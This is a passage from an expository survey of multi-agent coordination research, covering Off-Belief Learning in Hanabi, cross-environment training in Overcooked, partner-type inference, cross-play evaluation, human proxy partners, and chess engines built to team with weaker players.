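Hu and colleagues prove that $\pi_0$ completely determines $\pi_1$ once the designer fixes how much randomness to allow in choosing actions. Two developers who both started from random play would therefore, in principle, arrive at the same policy without communicating. The method can then use $\pi_1$ as the new fixed policy and train a second level, which assumes that past hints came from a player who was trying to be helpful. A third level can build on the second in the same way. Conventions return, but they develop from the literal meanings of hints rather than from accidents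 in one training run.

### What higher levels read into a hint

Fukushima and colleagues measured the convention gap of the agents that Hu and colleagues released, using 1,000 self-play games per level. The table combines these results with the two-player scores that Hu and colleagues reported for levels 1 to 4. The "clone" is a player trained to imitate human games from an online board-game site.

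| Level | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Score with clone | Predicted failure (%) | Actual failure (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 | 7.8 | 6.3 | +1.57 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 | 15.4 | 3.0 | +12.40 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 | 19.1 | 2.2 | +16.91 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 | 22.3 | 2.5 | +19.88 |
| 5 | – | – | – | 24.1 | 2.4 | +21.68 |

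Judged by the literal evidence alone, the cards that level 5 played were about three times as risky as those that level 1 played, yet they failed less than half as often. The higher levels were evidently getting information from the partner's choice of hint as well as from its content. Level 1 behaved much more literally, and knew for certain both the colour and number of over 60% of the cards it played.

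Most of the improvement in play came at level 2. The gap grew by another 9 points from level 2 to level 5, but the failure rate stayed between 2% and 3%. Level 5's gap is close to the +26.2 points of human pairs, but this doesn't show that the two use similar conventions.

Level 1 agents still had a small gap, probably because they choose helpful hints even though they read hints literally. Fukushima and colleagues tested one trained agent at each level in self-play, so their margins of error don't cover variation between training runs. At level 1 they could check for this variation by pairing five separately trained agents with each other, and they found a similar gap of +1.22 points.

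They also paired agents from different levels, which shows what can go wrong when a literal reader has a less literal partner. When the level 1 agent moved first and played with a level 5 partner, its overall gap was close to zero. But the cards that no hint had pointed out, which were only 4% of its plays, failed 19.5 percentage points more often than the literal evidence predicted. A possible reason, as with people and their AI partners, is that the level 1 agent learns nothing from a partner's silence about a card.

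Higher levels do worse with some partners. One partner, trained by Other-Play, used number hints to show which card to play. Scores with it peaked at 16.0 points at level 2 and fell to 14.5 at level 4. In three-player games, level 2 was also best with the clone.

The method guarantees a single solution only when players take turns. If two players choose a lever at the same time and score only by matching, there are no past moves to reinterpret, and the method becomes self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest treating the players as if they moved one after the other without seeing each other's choice, but the order may change the resulting policy. They also note that people, unlike their agents, adapt to a partner and form conventions during a game.

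For language models, Hayler and colleagues propose a method that takes much less work than retraining. Independent developers agree on a *coordination-friendly definition*, a short text of general principles for playing with strangers, and add it to their models' instructions. In the cat-and-dog game, models given such a text consistently removed the wall and took the safe 5 points. Hayler and colleagues also generated principles automatically, and these could do better than the handwritten ones. The method assumes that the partner has the same text and applies it in the same way, which may not be true of a person or another company's model.

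### Training with one partner in many places

Cross-environment cooperation keeps self-play and changes the task. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained a single Overcooked agent with itself in a constant supply of new kitchens. Their generator can produce up to $1.16\times10^{17}$ of them, all solvable. If $J_m$ is the score in kitchen $m$, the objective is

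$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M}}\; J_m(\pi,\pi)$$

Training on many layouts is meant to teach habits that are useful in almost any room, such as getting out of the other cook's way, instead of habits like "walk to the third square and press the button", which are useless when the room changes. Strangers are also more likely to share the general habits. Jha and colleagues first tried this in a simple game where two players earn points by standing on different green squares. The agent trained on many layouts scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout it had never seen, where perfect responses would earn 0.955.

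Fictitious Co-Play and E3T (a self-play method that makes the partner's moves partly random) both prepared agents for new partners. But in Overcooked, agents trained by either method in one kitchen scored zero in all 100 new kitchens.

However, varying the kitchen layout only removes habits that depend on the layout. Two cooks who always circle clockwise may do well in many kitchens without learning to deal with a partner who goes the other way. Jha and colleagues recognised that such shared habits could inflate cross-play scores, so they also paired agents trained by different methods. The approach also needs many related tasks that can be solved. Walls and pots can be rearranged in Overcooked, but it is less obvious what to vary in Hanabi.

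### Working out the partner's type during play

The other methods settle on a policy before the game starts, although that policy may itself respond to what the partner does. TALENTS, introduced in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), makes an explicit guess about the partner and revises it after every move. Its preparation has four steps:

1. Record games among a varied pool of artificial agents.
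2. Train a network to compress a stretch of play into a short code and to predict the player's next actions from that code.
3. Group the codes into clusters, and treat each cluster as a type of partner.
4. Train one agent with simulated partners of every type, telling it the type each time.

With a real partner nobody supplies the type, so the agent keeps a weight $w_c$ for each of the $K$ types. After each of the partner's actions, it raises the weights of the types that predicted the action well. If type $c$ gave the action a probability $p_c$, the update is

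$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\,p_c^{\,\eta}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, the $\tilde w_c$ sum to 1, and $\alpha$ is a small share that the types divide equally. The agent then acts on the type with the largest weight.

The shared part matters when a partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two types, $\eta=1$, and each action the partner takes has probability 0.8 under type A and 0.2 under type B. After ten such actions, A is ahead by about a million to one. If the partner then starts acting like B, the probabilities reverse. Without sharing, B needs eleven actions to take the lead. With $\alpha=0.02$, B's weight never falls below 1%, and it takes the lead after three. In an experiment that swapped the partner halfway through the game, the version without sharing failed to adjust and scored less in the second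 half.

The method assumes that a new partner resembles one of the types. Its mathematical guarantee is roughly that the agent's choices won't be much worse than those of the closest type, even if that type changes a few times. But the weights depend on how well each type predicts the partner's actions, and good predictions don't ensure a good score. If no type is close to the partner, even the best one may be a poor guide.

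TALENTS also did poorly in a kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone. When trained on a pool made by Fictitious Co-Play, it averaged 34 points with new artificial partners, against 56 for a plain best response to the same pool. The margins of error are wide, but the plain best response also scored higher with two other training pools. Many simulated partners were unhelpful, and in this kitchen a cook with an unhelpful partner can't make soup and gets hardly any reward to learn from. In a ring-shaped kitchen, where one cook can do more alone, TALENTS scored 596 against 289 for the plain best response.

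### How much self-play score to give up

Suppose a method loses $L$ points when the agent plays with a copy of itself and gains $G$ points when it plays with strangers. If a share $q$ of its games are with strangers, the method is worth using when $qG>(1-q)L$, which means

$$q>\frac{L}{L+G}$$

In the cat-and-dog game, agents trained by self-play learn a code that scores 10 when they play with themselves. Pairs from separate training runs score 10 about half the time and −10 the rest, for an average near 0. Removing the wall instead of relying on the code always earns 5. That is 5 points less than the code earns in self-play and about 5 more than it earns with strangers, so removing the wall is better on average only if more than half the games are with strangers. A company whose models mostly work with copies of themselves might reasonably prefer the code.

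The loss in self-play is much smaller in Hanabi. Other-Play reduced the stronger method's self-play score from 24.09 to 24.06, a difference within the margin of error, and raised its cross-play score by 4.4 points. Even if the small loss is real, playing fewer than 1% of games with partners from other training runs would be enough to make up for it.

How much Off-Belief Learning lowers the self-play score depends on the level. In the two-player comparison by Hu and colleagues, an Other-Play agent with the same network scored 24.14 in self-play and 8.55 with the clone. Level 1 scored 3.2 points lower than this agent in self-play and 5.0 points higher with the clone, so its average is higher only if more than about 39% of partners are like the clone and the rest are copies of the agent itself. Level 4 scored only 0.04 points lower in self-play and 8.2 points higher with the clone. There is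 little reason to stop at level 1 for such partners, though its self-play score of almost 21 is a useful measure of how well players can do without conventions.

These thresholds depend on who the strangers are, so calculating them requires at least a rough idea of the likely partners. If the strangers are other Other-Play agents, no value of $q$ makes the exchange worthwhile, because the level 4 agent loses points with them as well. With the partner that used number hints, Other-Play scored 22.8 and level 4 scored 14.5.

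Cross-environment training has a different drawback: a generalist may do worse in any one kitchen than an agent that practised there. Jha and colleagues trained copies of their agent for another 100 million steps of self-play, each in a single kitchen. The copies improved with new partners in those kitchens but got worse in unfamiliar kitchens. When paired with people, both the original agent and the copies scored lower than E3T, which had trained only in the test kitchens. Specialising makes sense for a robot that will stay in one room, but the E3T agents scored zero in kitchens they hadn't trained in.

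## Tests with artificial partners

Researchers usually test a new training method with other trained agents long before they test it with people. They often show the results in a *cross-play matrix*, a table of the average score for each pairing. The invented example below has three agents from separate runs of one method.

| | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 20 | 4 | 18 |
| K2 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
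| K3 | 18 | 2 | 20 |

The diagonal contains each agent's score with a copy of itself, and the other cells contain the cross-play scores. If $M_{ij}$ is the score of agent $i$ with agent $j$, and there are $n$ agents, the two averages are

$$\text{self-play}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i M_{ii}\qquad\qquad \text{cross-play}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}M_{ij}$$

which gives 20 and 8. The diagonal is high because an agent always shares its own conventions. K1 and K3 happen to have learned similar conventions, but K2 learned different ones and fails with both. No pair scores anywhere near 8, so the average is a poor guide to any particular pairing.

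Suppose the agents from another method, L, score 15 in self-play and 14 in cross-play. K does better in self-play, with 20, but worse in cross-play, with 8. Averaging K's whole table, including the diagonal, would give 12 and understate its weakness in cross-play. Small matrices also contain less information than their number of cells suggests. K's six cross-play cells come from only three training runs, and if K2 had learned the same conventions as K1, the cross-play average would have been about 19.

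### Correcting for the partner's ability

An agent may score low because its partner is weak. Suppose agents X and Y each play with a strong partner and a weak one, and the best possible score is 100 with the strong partner and 20 with the weak one.

| | Strong partner | Weak partner | Average score | Average share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 4 | 42 | 50% |
| Y | 70 | 12 | 41 | 65% |

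X has the higher average score, but Y gets closer to what each partner allows. For an agent $\pi$ and a partner $\rho$, the share is

$$\frac{J(\pi,\rho)}{\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\rho)}$$

where the denominator is the score of the best response to that partner. ZSC-Eval, a test kit for zero-shot coordination that appeared in 2024, compares agents with best responses in this way.

Researchers have to estimate the denominator by training an agent with each partner, and if that agent falls short of the best possible score, the shares come out too high. The correction also gives more weight to results with the weak partner. Y leads by only 8 points with that partner, but this is 40% of the points available. X still earns more points on average if more than 44% of real partners resemble the strong partner and the rest resemble the weak one.

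Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, followed ZSC-Eval's procedure to choose test partners for a cooking game in which each cook sees only the nearby squares. For each kitchen, they trained 24 candidate partners with rewards or penalties for particular habits, such as washing plates. They also trained a best response to each candidate and counted what these best responses did during play. They picked the 12 candidates whose best responses differed most from one another. Testing with two partners adds little if both call for the same behaviour from a teammate, even if the partners themselves look very different.

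Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. In 2021, Knott and colleagues proposed hand-written robustness tests for Overcooked to find them. The designer sets up a specific situation and checks whether the agent does something sensible. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, describe a situation that would make a good test. They played in the simplest kitchen with agents that Carroll and colleagues had released. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept putting an onion down and picking it up again, although they could still do everything needed to make soup. A failed test is easy to diagnose, but the tests cover only situations that somebody thought of.

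### Unfamiliar positions or clashing conventions

The agents in those games probably failed because they had rarely or never seen plates in those places. They had no convention that clashed with the person's. Gessler and colleagues argue that unfamiliar positions explain most cross-play failures in Overcooked, which would make the game a poor test of zero-shot coordination.

A variant of the cat-and-dog game illustrates the difference. Alice presses one of several buttons, which lights one of twice as many numbered bulbs. An odd number means one animal and an even number the other, whichever button she presses, so Bob doesn't need any agreement with her. But ten pairs trained by self-play did badly when the researchers mixed them, because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with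 all ten Alices.

To test the idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by self-play from varied starting positions. To collect these positions, they had the agents in the second group play in every pairing and saved every tenth position. Each agent in that group then continued its self-play from positions drawn at random from the collection. The researchers repeated this process ten times. The agents never trained with each other, so they could not settle on a convention together.

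| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already cooperated as well with each other as with copies of themselves. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, varied starts nearly eliminated the gap between self-play and cross-play. They removed more than half of the gap in Counter Circuit, but only about 40% in Coordination Ring.

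Unfamiliar positions are therefore a large part of the explanation, though clashing conventions may account for the remaining gaps. The training runs in the varied group were also not fully independent, because each agent practised from positions that the other nine had helped to create. This may have made the habits of all ten more similar.

For someone who wants an agent that works with people, the cause of a failure may matter less than the failure. People leave plates in odd places, and an agent that stops working when they do is a bad partner. The objection is more serious for claims about training methods. A method can raise cross-play scores in Overcooked by preparing agents for more positions, without teaching them anything about partners. Consistent with this, cross-environment cooperation succeeds with new partners even though it trains agents with the same partner and varies only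 the kitchen.

Gessler and colleagues also built new kitchens where they expected that handling unfamiliar positions would not be enough. Each cook sees only part of the room, and only one can see the current recipe. In the "grounded" kitchen, that cook can give up points to press a button that reveals the recipe to the other, much as Alice could to remove the wall. The "demonstration" kitchen has no button, so the other cook has to work out the recipe from the ingredients that go into the pot. The table gives results for the simpler version of each kitchen. Wrong deliveries can reduce the score, so averages can be negative.

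| Method | Grounded: self-play | Grounded: cross-play | Demonstration: self-play | Demonstration: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 | −55 | 172 | 36 |
| Varied starts | 156 | −17 | 170 | 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 | 4 | 149 | 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 | 46 | 22 | 1 |

In the grounded kitchen, Fictitious Co-Play scores lowest in self-play and highest in cross-play, while ordinary self-play drops from nearly tied for first to last. In the demonstration kitchen, Fictitious Co-Play scores lowest on both tests. Cross-play scores vary widely between pairings, with standard deviations of 47 to 124 points in the grounded kitchen, so small differences there mean little. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population for Fictitious Co-Play, and a larger one might do better.

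Varied starts helped much less in the grounded kitchen, as the researchers expected, but they tripled the cross-play score in the demonstration kitchen. Scores in a kitchen designed to test communication can therefore partly depend on whether agents cope with unfamiliar positions.

### The Hanabi proxy challenge

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge tests agents with the human proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues made for Hanabi, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. The self-play stage of their training, with its penalty for straying from the clone, minimised

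$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{game}}(\pi)\;+\;\lambda\sum_a \pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

where $L_{\text{game}}$ is the ordinary self-play objective, written so that better play lowers it. The sum, taken in each position and then averaged, grows when the new policy $\pi$ gives little probability to moves that the clone often makes. The weight $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.3 for the four proxies.

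To test the penalty's effect, the researchers trained eight two-player agents from a single clone, with $\lambda$ ranging from 0 to 0.7. Without the penalty, the agent's first choice matched the human move 33% of the time, compared with 67% for both the clone and the agent with the strongest penalty. The unpenalised agent still had a higher average score in self-play than the strongly penalised one, which lost all its lives in 113 of 5,000 games. With the clone as partner, however, the unpenalised agent did badly, while the strongly penalised one still played well.

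This is a clear ranking reversal, since the two agents differed only in the penalty. But the penalty had kept one agent's behaviour close to that of the clone used as the partner, so the test favoured that agent. It doesn't show which agent would do better with a person.

The researchers also paired their finished proxies with clones. A three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself, but 18.92 with two proxies. An agent that started from the same clone and was trained further without the penalty averaged 6.93 with two proxies. The proxies had therefore kept conventions compatible with the clone's. The proxies also had about as much information from hints about the cards they played as people did.

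However, these checks compare the proxies with clones and records from hanab.live, so a good score with the proxies is evidence about partners who use that site's conventions, known as H-Group. The three-player proxies are also less convincing. Their first choice matches the human move only 43% to 44% of the time, and their self-play average is about 2 points below the average of the recorded games. (The records include no games with a score of zero, so they may exaggerate how well people do.)

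Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies and most of the recordings private. If the proxies were public, developers could train an agent as a best response to them, and its score would be a poor measure of how it plays with anyone else. Entrants get 3,079 games to learn from. They register their experiment in advance, then get access to the proxies for a single evaluation of 1,000 games for each number of players.

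Access to data makes a large difference to scores. A best response to a clone of the full private collection averages 22.59 points with the two-player proxies, almost the same as the proxies' self-play average of 22.76. When the clone is trained only on the public games, the average is 19.41. The table shows the first leaderboard, from 2025. The last column measures errors in predicting human moves in two-player games, so lower is better.

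| Agent | Two players: average | Two players: median | Three players: average | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | – | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved by penalised self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 0.96 |
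| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | – |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0.86 |

The clone predicts people's actions best but plays worst with the proxies. The best response to a clone has the second-highest two-player score but the second-worst predictions. Imitating people and cooperating with them are evidently different skills. Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play have almost the same average, but Other-Play's median is 3 points higher, which suggests that Other-Play more often either plays well or loses everything.

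The leaderboard doesn't include self-play scores, so it can't show on its own whether these agents rank differently in self-play than with the proxies. Hu and colleagues' tests allow a partial comparison: Other-Play and level 4 agents scored almost equally in self-play, but level 4 is 7 points ahead with the proxies. Conventions may not explain the whole difference, because Dizdarević and colleagues used the original level 4 agent but trained a new Other-Play agent with a simpler network.

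In three-player games, the tested agent sometimes fills two of the seats, so its score depends partly on how well it plays with a copy of itself. The results for DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, are less certain because they come from only 100 games. The printed instructions for the model swapped the starting numbers of hint tokens and lives, although its description of the current position listed both correctly. These scores are a weak guide to what later language models can do.

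### Partners with human-like delays

Proxies need many recorded games. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) instead gave artificial partners some of the physical limits that people have. Their game is a version of Lunar Lander in which two players land a spacecraft. One controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone.

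The artificial partner controls the side thrusters. On average, it sees the craft 80 to 110 milliseconds late and takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key. It must then wait 120 to 150 milliseconds before starting a new input. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. The researchers trained 45 such partners, each with its own delays and sensitivity to these changes, and then trained agents to control the main engine alongside them.

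In a pilot, 20 people played the game alone, and the researchers compared them with delayed and ordinary agents. People pressed a side thruster for 299 milliseconds on average, delayed agents for 280 and ordinary agents for 47. Across 22 measures of play, the delayed agents were closer to people overall, but the ordinary agents were closer on five, including how often neither control was in use. The delayed agents were still about 3.5 times as far from the human players as two random halves of the human group were from each other.

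Simmons and colleagues then compared their method with three others: Fictitious Co-Play, population-based training, and joint training of the two players. They trained ten agents with each method and tested them with new partners produced by all four methods. The scores are average returns, which are higher for gentle landings near the pad and lower for crashes and fuel use.

| Agent's training | Partners from its own procedure | Partners from the other three | Change |
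|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 |
| Joint training | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 |

Only the agents trained with delayed partners improved when the partners changed, but Simmons and colleagues caution that the changes in score are not directly comparable. Agents from all four methods scored lowest with delayed partners. The agents trained with delayed partners therefore moved from the hardest group of partners to easier ones, while the others had the hardest group added to their test.

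A fair comparison needs the same partners on both sides. The paper reports differences between the methods for several groups of partners, and subtracting these from the scores above gives approximate results for two of the methods:

| Agent's training | With delayed partners | With Fictitious Co-Play partners | With the other two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed partners | 203.4 | 276.6 | 261.6 |
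| Fictitious Co-Play | 182.6 | 280.1 | 257.6 |

With the two kinds of partner that neither agent trained with, the difference is only 4 points and could be due to chance. With delayed partners, the agents that trained with them score 20.8 points higher, but this lead is also uncertain because its 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 43.7. Most of the 47.6-point fall for Fictitious Co-Play reflects harder partners, since the agents trained with delayed partners also score about 34 points lower with the other three kinds of partner than with Fictitious Co-Play partners.

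Simmons and colleagues have planned a study to test whether cross-play rankings stay the same when the partners are people. A hundred participants will play 20 rounds with an agent from each of the four methods, and 20 rounds alone before and after. Ten separately trained agents will represent each method, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run. When the paper appeared in 2026, the study had ethical approval but had not yet taken place, so the paper has no results for these agents with human partners.

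### What only play with people can establish

If an agent fails with a competent artificial partner that uses sensible conventions, it will probably fail with some people too. Success is harder to interpret because the researchers chose the partners. Adding more artificial partners makes the test broader, but it can't show which of them people resemble or how common each type is among people.

Unlike these partners, people may also get used to an agent's habits over several games, or lose patience and stop cooperating. The Hanabi proxies keep track of the current game, so they can respond to a surprising move, but they don't carry what they learn into the next game. The proxies' scores don't measure whether anyone would want to play with the agent again.

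To show that a test with artificial partners predicts results with people, researchers need to score the same agents, preferably many of them, with both. Yang and colleagues had 66 people play the cooking game with three of the agents they had tested with artificial partners. Their own agent came first with both kinds of partner, but two unrelated rankings of three agents would agree on the winner a third of the time.

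## Chess engines paired with weaker players

Chess has artificial players at every level, from engines far stronger than any human to programs that imitate amateurs' mistakes. Researchers can therefore pair a very strong player with a weak one to test whether strength alone makes a good partner. It doesn't always, since several engines that lose most of their ordinary games to Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source engine, beat it when each side has to share the choice of moves with a weak player.

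The weak player in such a test should make human mistakes if the results are to apply well to people. The usual way to weaken an engine is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) compared 15 versions of Stockfish weakened this way with people in recorded online games. The versions chose the human move 33% to 41% of the time, and all of them matched strong players more often than weak ones. Even for fairly weak players, the best predictor was usually one of the strongest versions.

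Leela learned by self-play, so another way to weaken it is to stop its training early. The strongest version tested matched 46% of human moves and the weakest at most 26%, but each version's accuracy varied little with the rating of the players it was predicting. A weakened engine can therefore win as often as an amateur while making quite different mistakes.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia by behavioural cloning, training a network like Leela's on human games instead of self-play. They made nine versions for ratings from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games between players of similar rating. A rating summarises past results, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64% of the points. Maia plays the move it predicts a person is most likely to choose, without searching ahead. Adding even a small search made it 5 to 10 percentage points less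 accurate at predicting human moves. The versions matched 46% to 53% of human moves, and each was most accurate for players close to its own rating.

### How well programs now predict human moves

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared Maia with its successors on 884,049 positions from online games:

| Model | Approach | Human moves predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | A separate network for each rating range | 51.6 |
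| Maia-2 | One network for all ratings | 52.0 |
| Allie | Treats the game as a sequence of moves, like text | 55.7 |
| Allie with search | Also looks ahead | 55.9 |
| Maia-3 | Works from the 64 squares and the last few positions | 57.1 |

No model is likely to predict players' moves with close to 100% accuracy, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Accuracy improves a little when the model can use the individual player's past games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports a gain of about 1.9 percentage points from only 20 games.

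The comparison leaves out moves made after either player's clock has fallen below 30 seconds, when people play worst. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical models and gave only one of them clock information. When people had more than half their time left, their moves were on average 60 centipawns worse than the engine's best move. With less than 5% left, they were 136 centipawns worse. At that stage, the model without clock information played about 15 centipawns a move better than people did, while the other was within 2 centipawns of the human average. A stand-in that ignores the clock therefore plays too well when a real partner is most likely to blunder.

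A larger model with clock information also correctly predicted slightly more moves than Maia-3 under Maia-3's own test conditions (57.9% against 57.5%). Its lead grew to 1.3 percentage points when the test included very fast games and time trouble, neither of which Maia-3 had trained on. Dziwniel and Lu have not tested whether people find the model more human to play against.

### Sharing the moves with a weak partner

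*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used two chess variants in which each side is a team of one strong and one weak player. The weak player was usually Maia 1100, which imitates people at about the 20th percentile on the chess site Lichess. In *tag team*, a coin toss before every move decides which partner makes it, and the partners can't consult. In *hand and brain*, which people also play, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner (the hand) chooses a move for a piece of that type.

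In either game, a move that is excellent for a strong player can be a bad choice with a weaker partner. Suppose Leela could sacrifice a rook to reach a position that wins only if its side finds the next five moves. Leela would find all five, but in tag team it plays only about half of its side's moves. If Maia finds each with probability 0.3, every move has a $0.5+0.5\times0.3=0.65$ chance of being right, and the chance of getting all five is $0.65^5$, about 12%. A quieter move that gives the team a 60% chance of winning is much better, although Leela would rate it lower. Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster, has said that as the brain he often picks inferior moves that suit a weaker hand.

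Hamade and colleagues built three agents that take the partner into account:

- The *look-ahead agent* considers up to five promising moves in tag team. For each one it simulates the next two moves, one by the opponents and one by its own side, using copies of the other players.
- The *tree-search agent* is Maia with a search like Leela's added. Maia's network supplies both the likely moves and the evaluations, so the search expects everyone to play roughly like Maia. It doesn't use a strong engine at all.
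- The *attuned agent* starts as Leela and trains further on a set of 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia. It learns how positions turn out when a weak player makes some of the moves.

The coin can produce four combinations of players for the two simulated moves. If $w(m,s)$ is the chance of winning after move $m$ and combination $s$, as estimated by Leela, the look-ahead agent plays the move that maximises

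$$\frac14\sum_{s} w(m,s)$$

In hand and brain, the engine considers the moves Maia is likely to make with each type of piece and names the type whose moves are best on average.

### Losing to Leela alone and beating it in teams

Each agent teamed with Maia 1100 against a team of Leela and Maia 1100, and also played Leela one-on-one at ordinary chess. Hamade and colleagues used a small version of Leela, but they estimate its rating at about 3050, which is superhuman. The table shows the percentage of points each agent took, counting a draw as half a point.

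| Strong player | Ordinary chess | Tag team | Hand and brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead agent | 14.0 | 66.5 | 55–56.5 |
| Tree-search agent | 0.5 | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Attuned agent | 12.5 or 4.5 | 55.0 | 55–56 |
| Maia 1100 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 27.5 |

(The attuned agent has two ordinary-chess scores because Hamade and colleagues trained a version for each team game. They also give two slightly different hand-and-brain scores for some agents.)

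The three agents' team scores have standard errors of about half a point, so their wins are very unlikely to be due to chance. Leela scores 86% against the look-ahead agent when they play alone, but only 33.5% when each has Maia as a partner. The tree-search agent loses almost every ordinary game but beats Leela in both team games.

A variant of the attuned agent that learned only from Leela's moves in the team games, not Maia's, shows the same trade-off. It was much stronger at ordinary chess, scoring 36.5% of the points against Leela, but its tag-team score fell to 52%. It also trained on four times as many games, so the choice of moves may not be the only cause.

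The last row of the table shows that Maia does very badly as the strong partner, even though it is as weak and as similar to its partner as a player could be. Leela's excess strength therefore can't be the only reason it partners Maia poorly. In hand and brain, a Maia that chose all its own moves scored 40% against Leela's team, which was better than with another Maia as the brain but still a clear loss. The successful agents gave up some strength but gained more than they lost by taking the weak players into account.

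### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

To find out where the gains came from, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced the mover's chance of winning, as judged by Leela. The best move costs nothing. In the look-ahead agent's tag-team games, the average costs in percentage points were:

| | Leela's team | Look-ahead agent's team |
|---|---|---|
| Move by the strong partner | 1.16 | 1.37 |
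| Move by Maia | 4.21 | 3.37 |
| One move by each | 5.37 | 4.74 |

The look-ahead agent's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, but its partner lost 0.84 points less per move than Leela's partner did. This gain was four times as large as the loss from the agent's weaker moves.

Both weak players were copies of Maia 1100, so one of them must have faced easier decisions. The agent could have helped its partner, set traps for the opposing Maia, or both. The test for traps compared the opposing Maia's moves just after the agent had moved with its moves just after the agent's partner had moved. The opposing Maia lost 1.38 points more on the moves that followed the agent's. For Leela, the difference was −0.27, so Leela set no effective traps.

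In a similar comparison for the agent's own partner, the agent's previous move saved that partner 0.61 points when the opposing Maia moved in between, and 1.88 when Leela did. The savings for Leela's partner were only 0.30 and 0.12.

Hamade and colleagues then built two versions of the look-ahead agent, one that could only trick the opposing Maia and one that could only help its partner. The first looked just one move ahead and scored 62.5%. The second assumed that Leela would always make the opposing move, and it scored 57%. Both beat Leela's team, but tricking the opponent gained more than helping the partner. A tag-team score therefore partly measures how well an agent exploits a weak opponent, as total winnings do in poker, rather than how well it cooperates.

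The tree-search agent's success in hand and brain also came partly from the opponents' mistakes. The agent was more likely than Leela to name the piece Maia would have moved anyway, so Maia less often had to find a move for a piece it would not have chosen. The agent's guidance still made Maia's moves about 0.2 points worse on average than Maia's own choices would have been. But when the agent got Maia to play a different move that the agent preferred, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 when Leela did the same.

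### When the weak player changes

The agents' advantage depends on how well they predict the weak players. Hamade and colleagues tested this in tag team with Maia 1900 and with a version of Stockfish weakened to the level of Maia 1100. The look-ahead agent's scores against Leela's team were:

| Weak player the agent was designed for | With Maia 1100 | With Maia 1900 | With weakened Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
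| Maia 1100 | 66.5 | 53.0 | 44.0 |
| Maia 1900 | 55.0 | 65.5 | – |
| Weakened Stockfish | 43.5 | – | 55.0 |

An agent designed for Maia 1100 still wins with Maia 1900, but it loses with the weakened Stockfish, which is as strong as Maia 1100 but makes different mistakes.

Designing for too weak a partner led to worse results than designing for too strong a partner. The tree-search agent designed for Maia 1100 scored 41.5% with Maia 1900, while the one designed for Maia 1900 scored 51% with Maia 1100. Hamade and colleagues suggest that agents designed for the weaker partner take more risks to set traps, and that these risks backfire when the opponent avoids the traps.

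The researchers also used 23 models of individual Lichess players as the weak player. The look-ahead agent didn't have these models and relied on the general Maia version closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team when paired with 18 of the 23 models. A rough model of the partner was usually enough to win, though by a much smaller margin than with an exact model.

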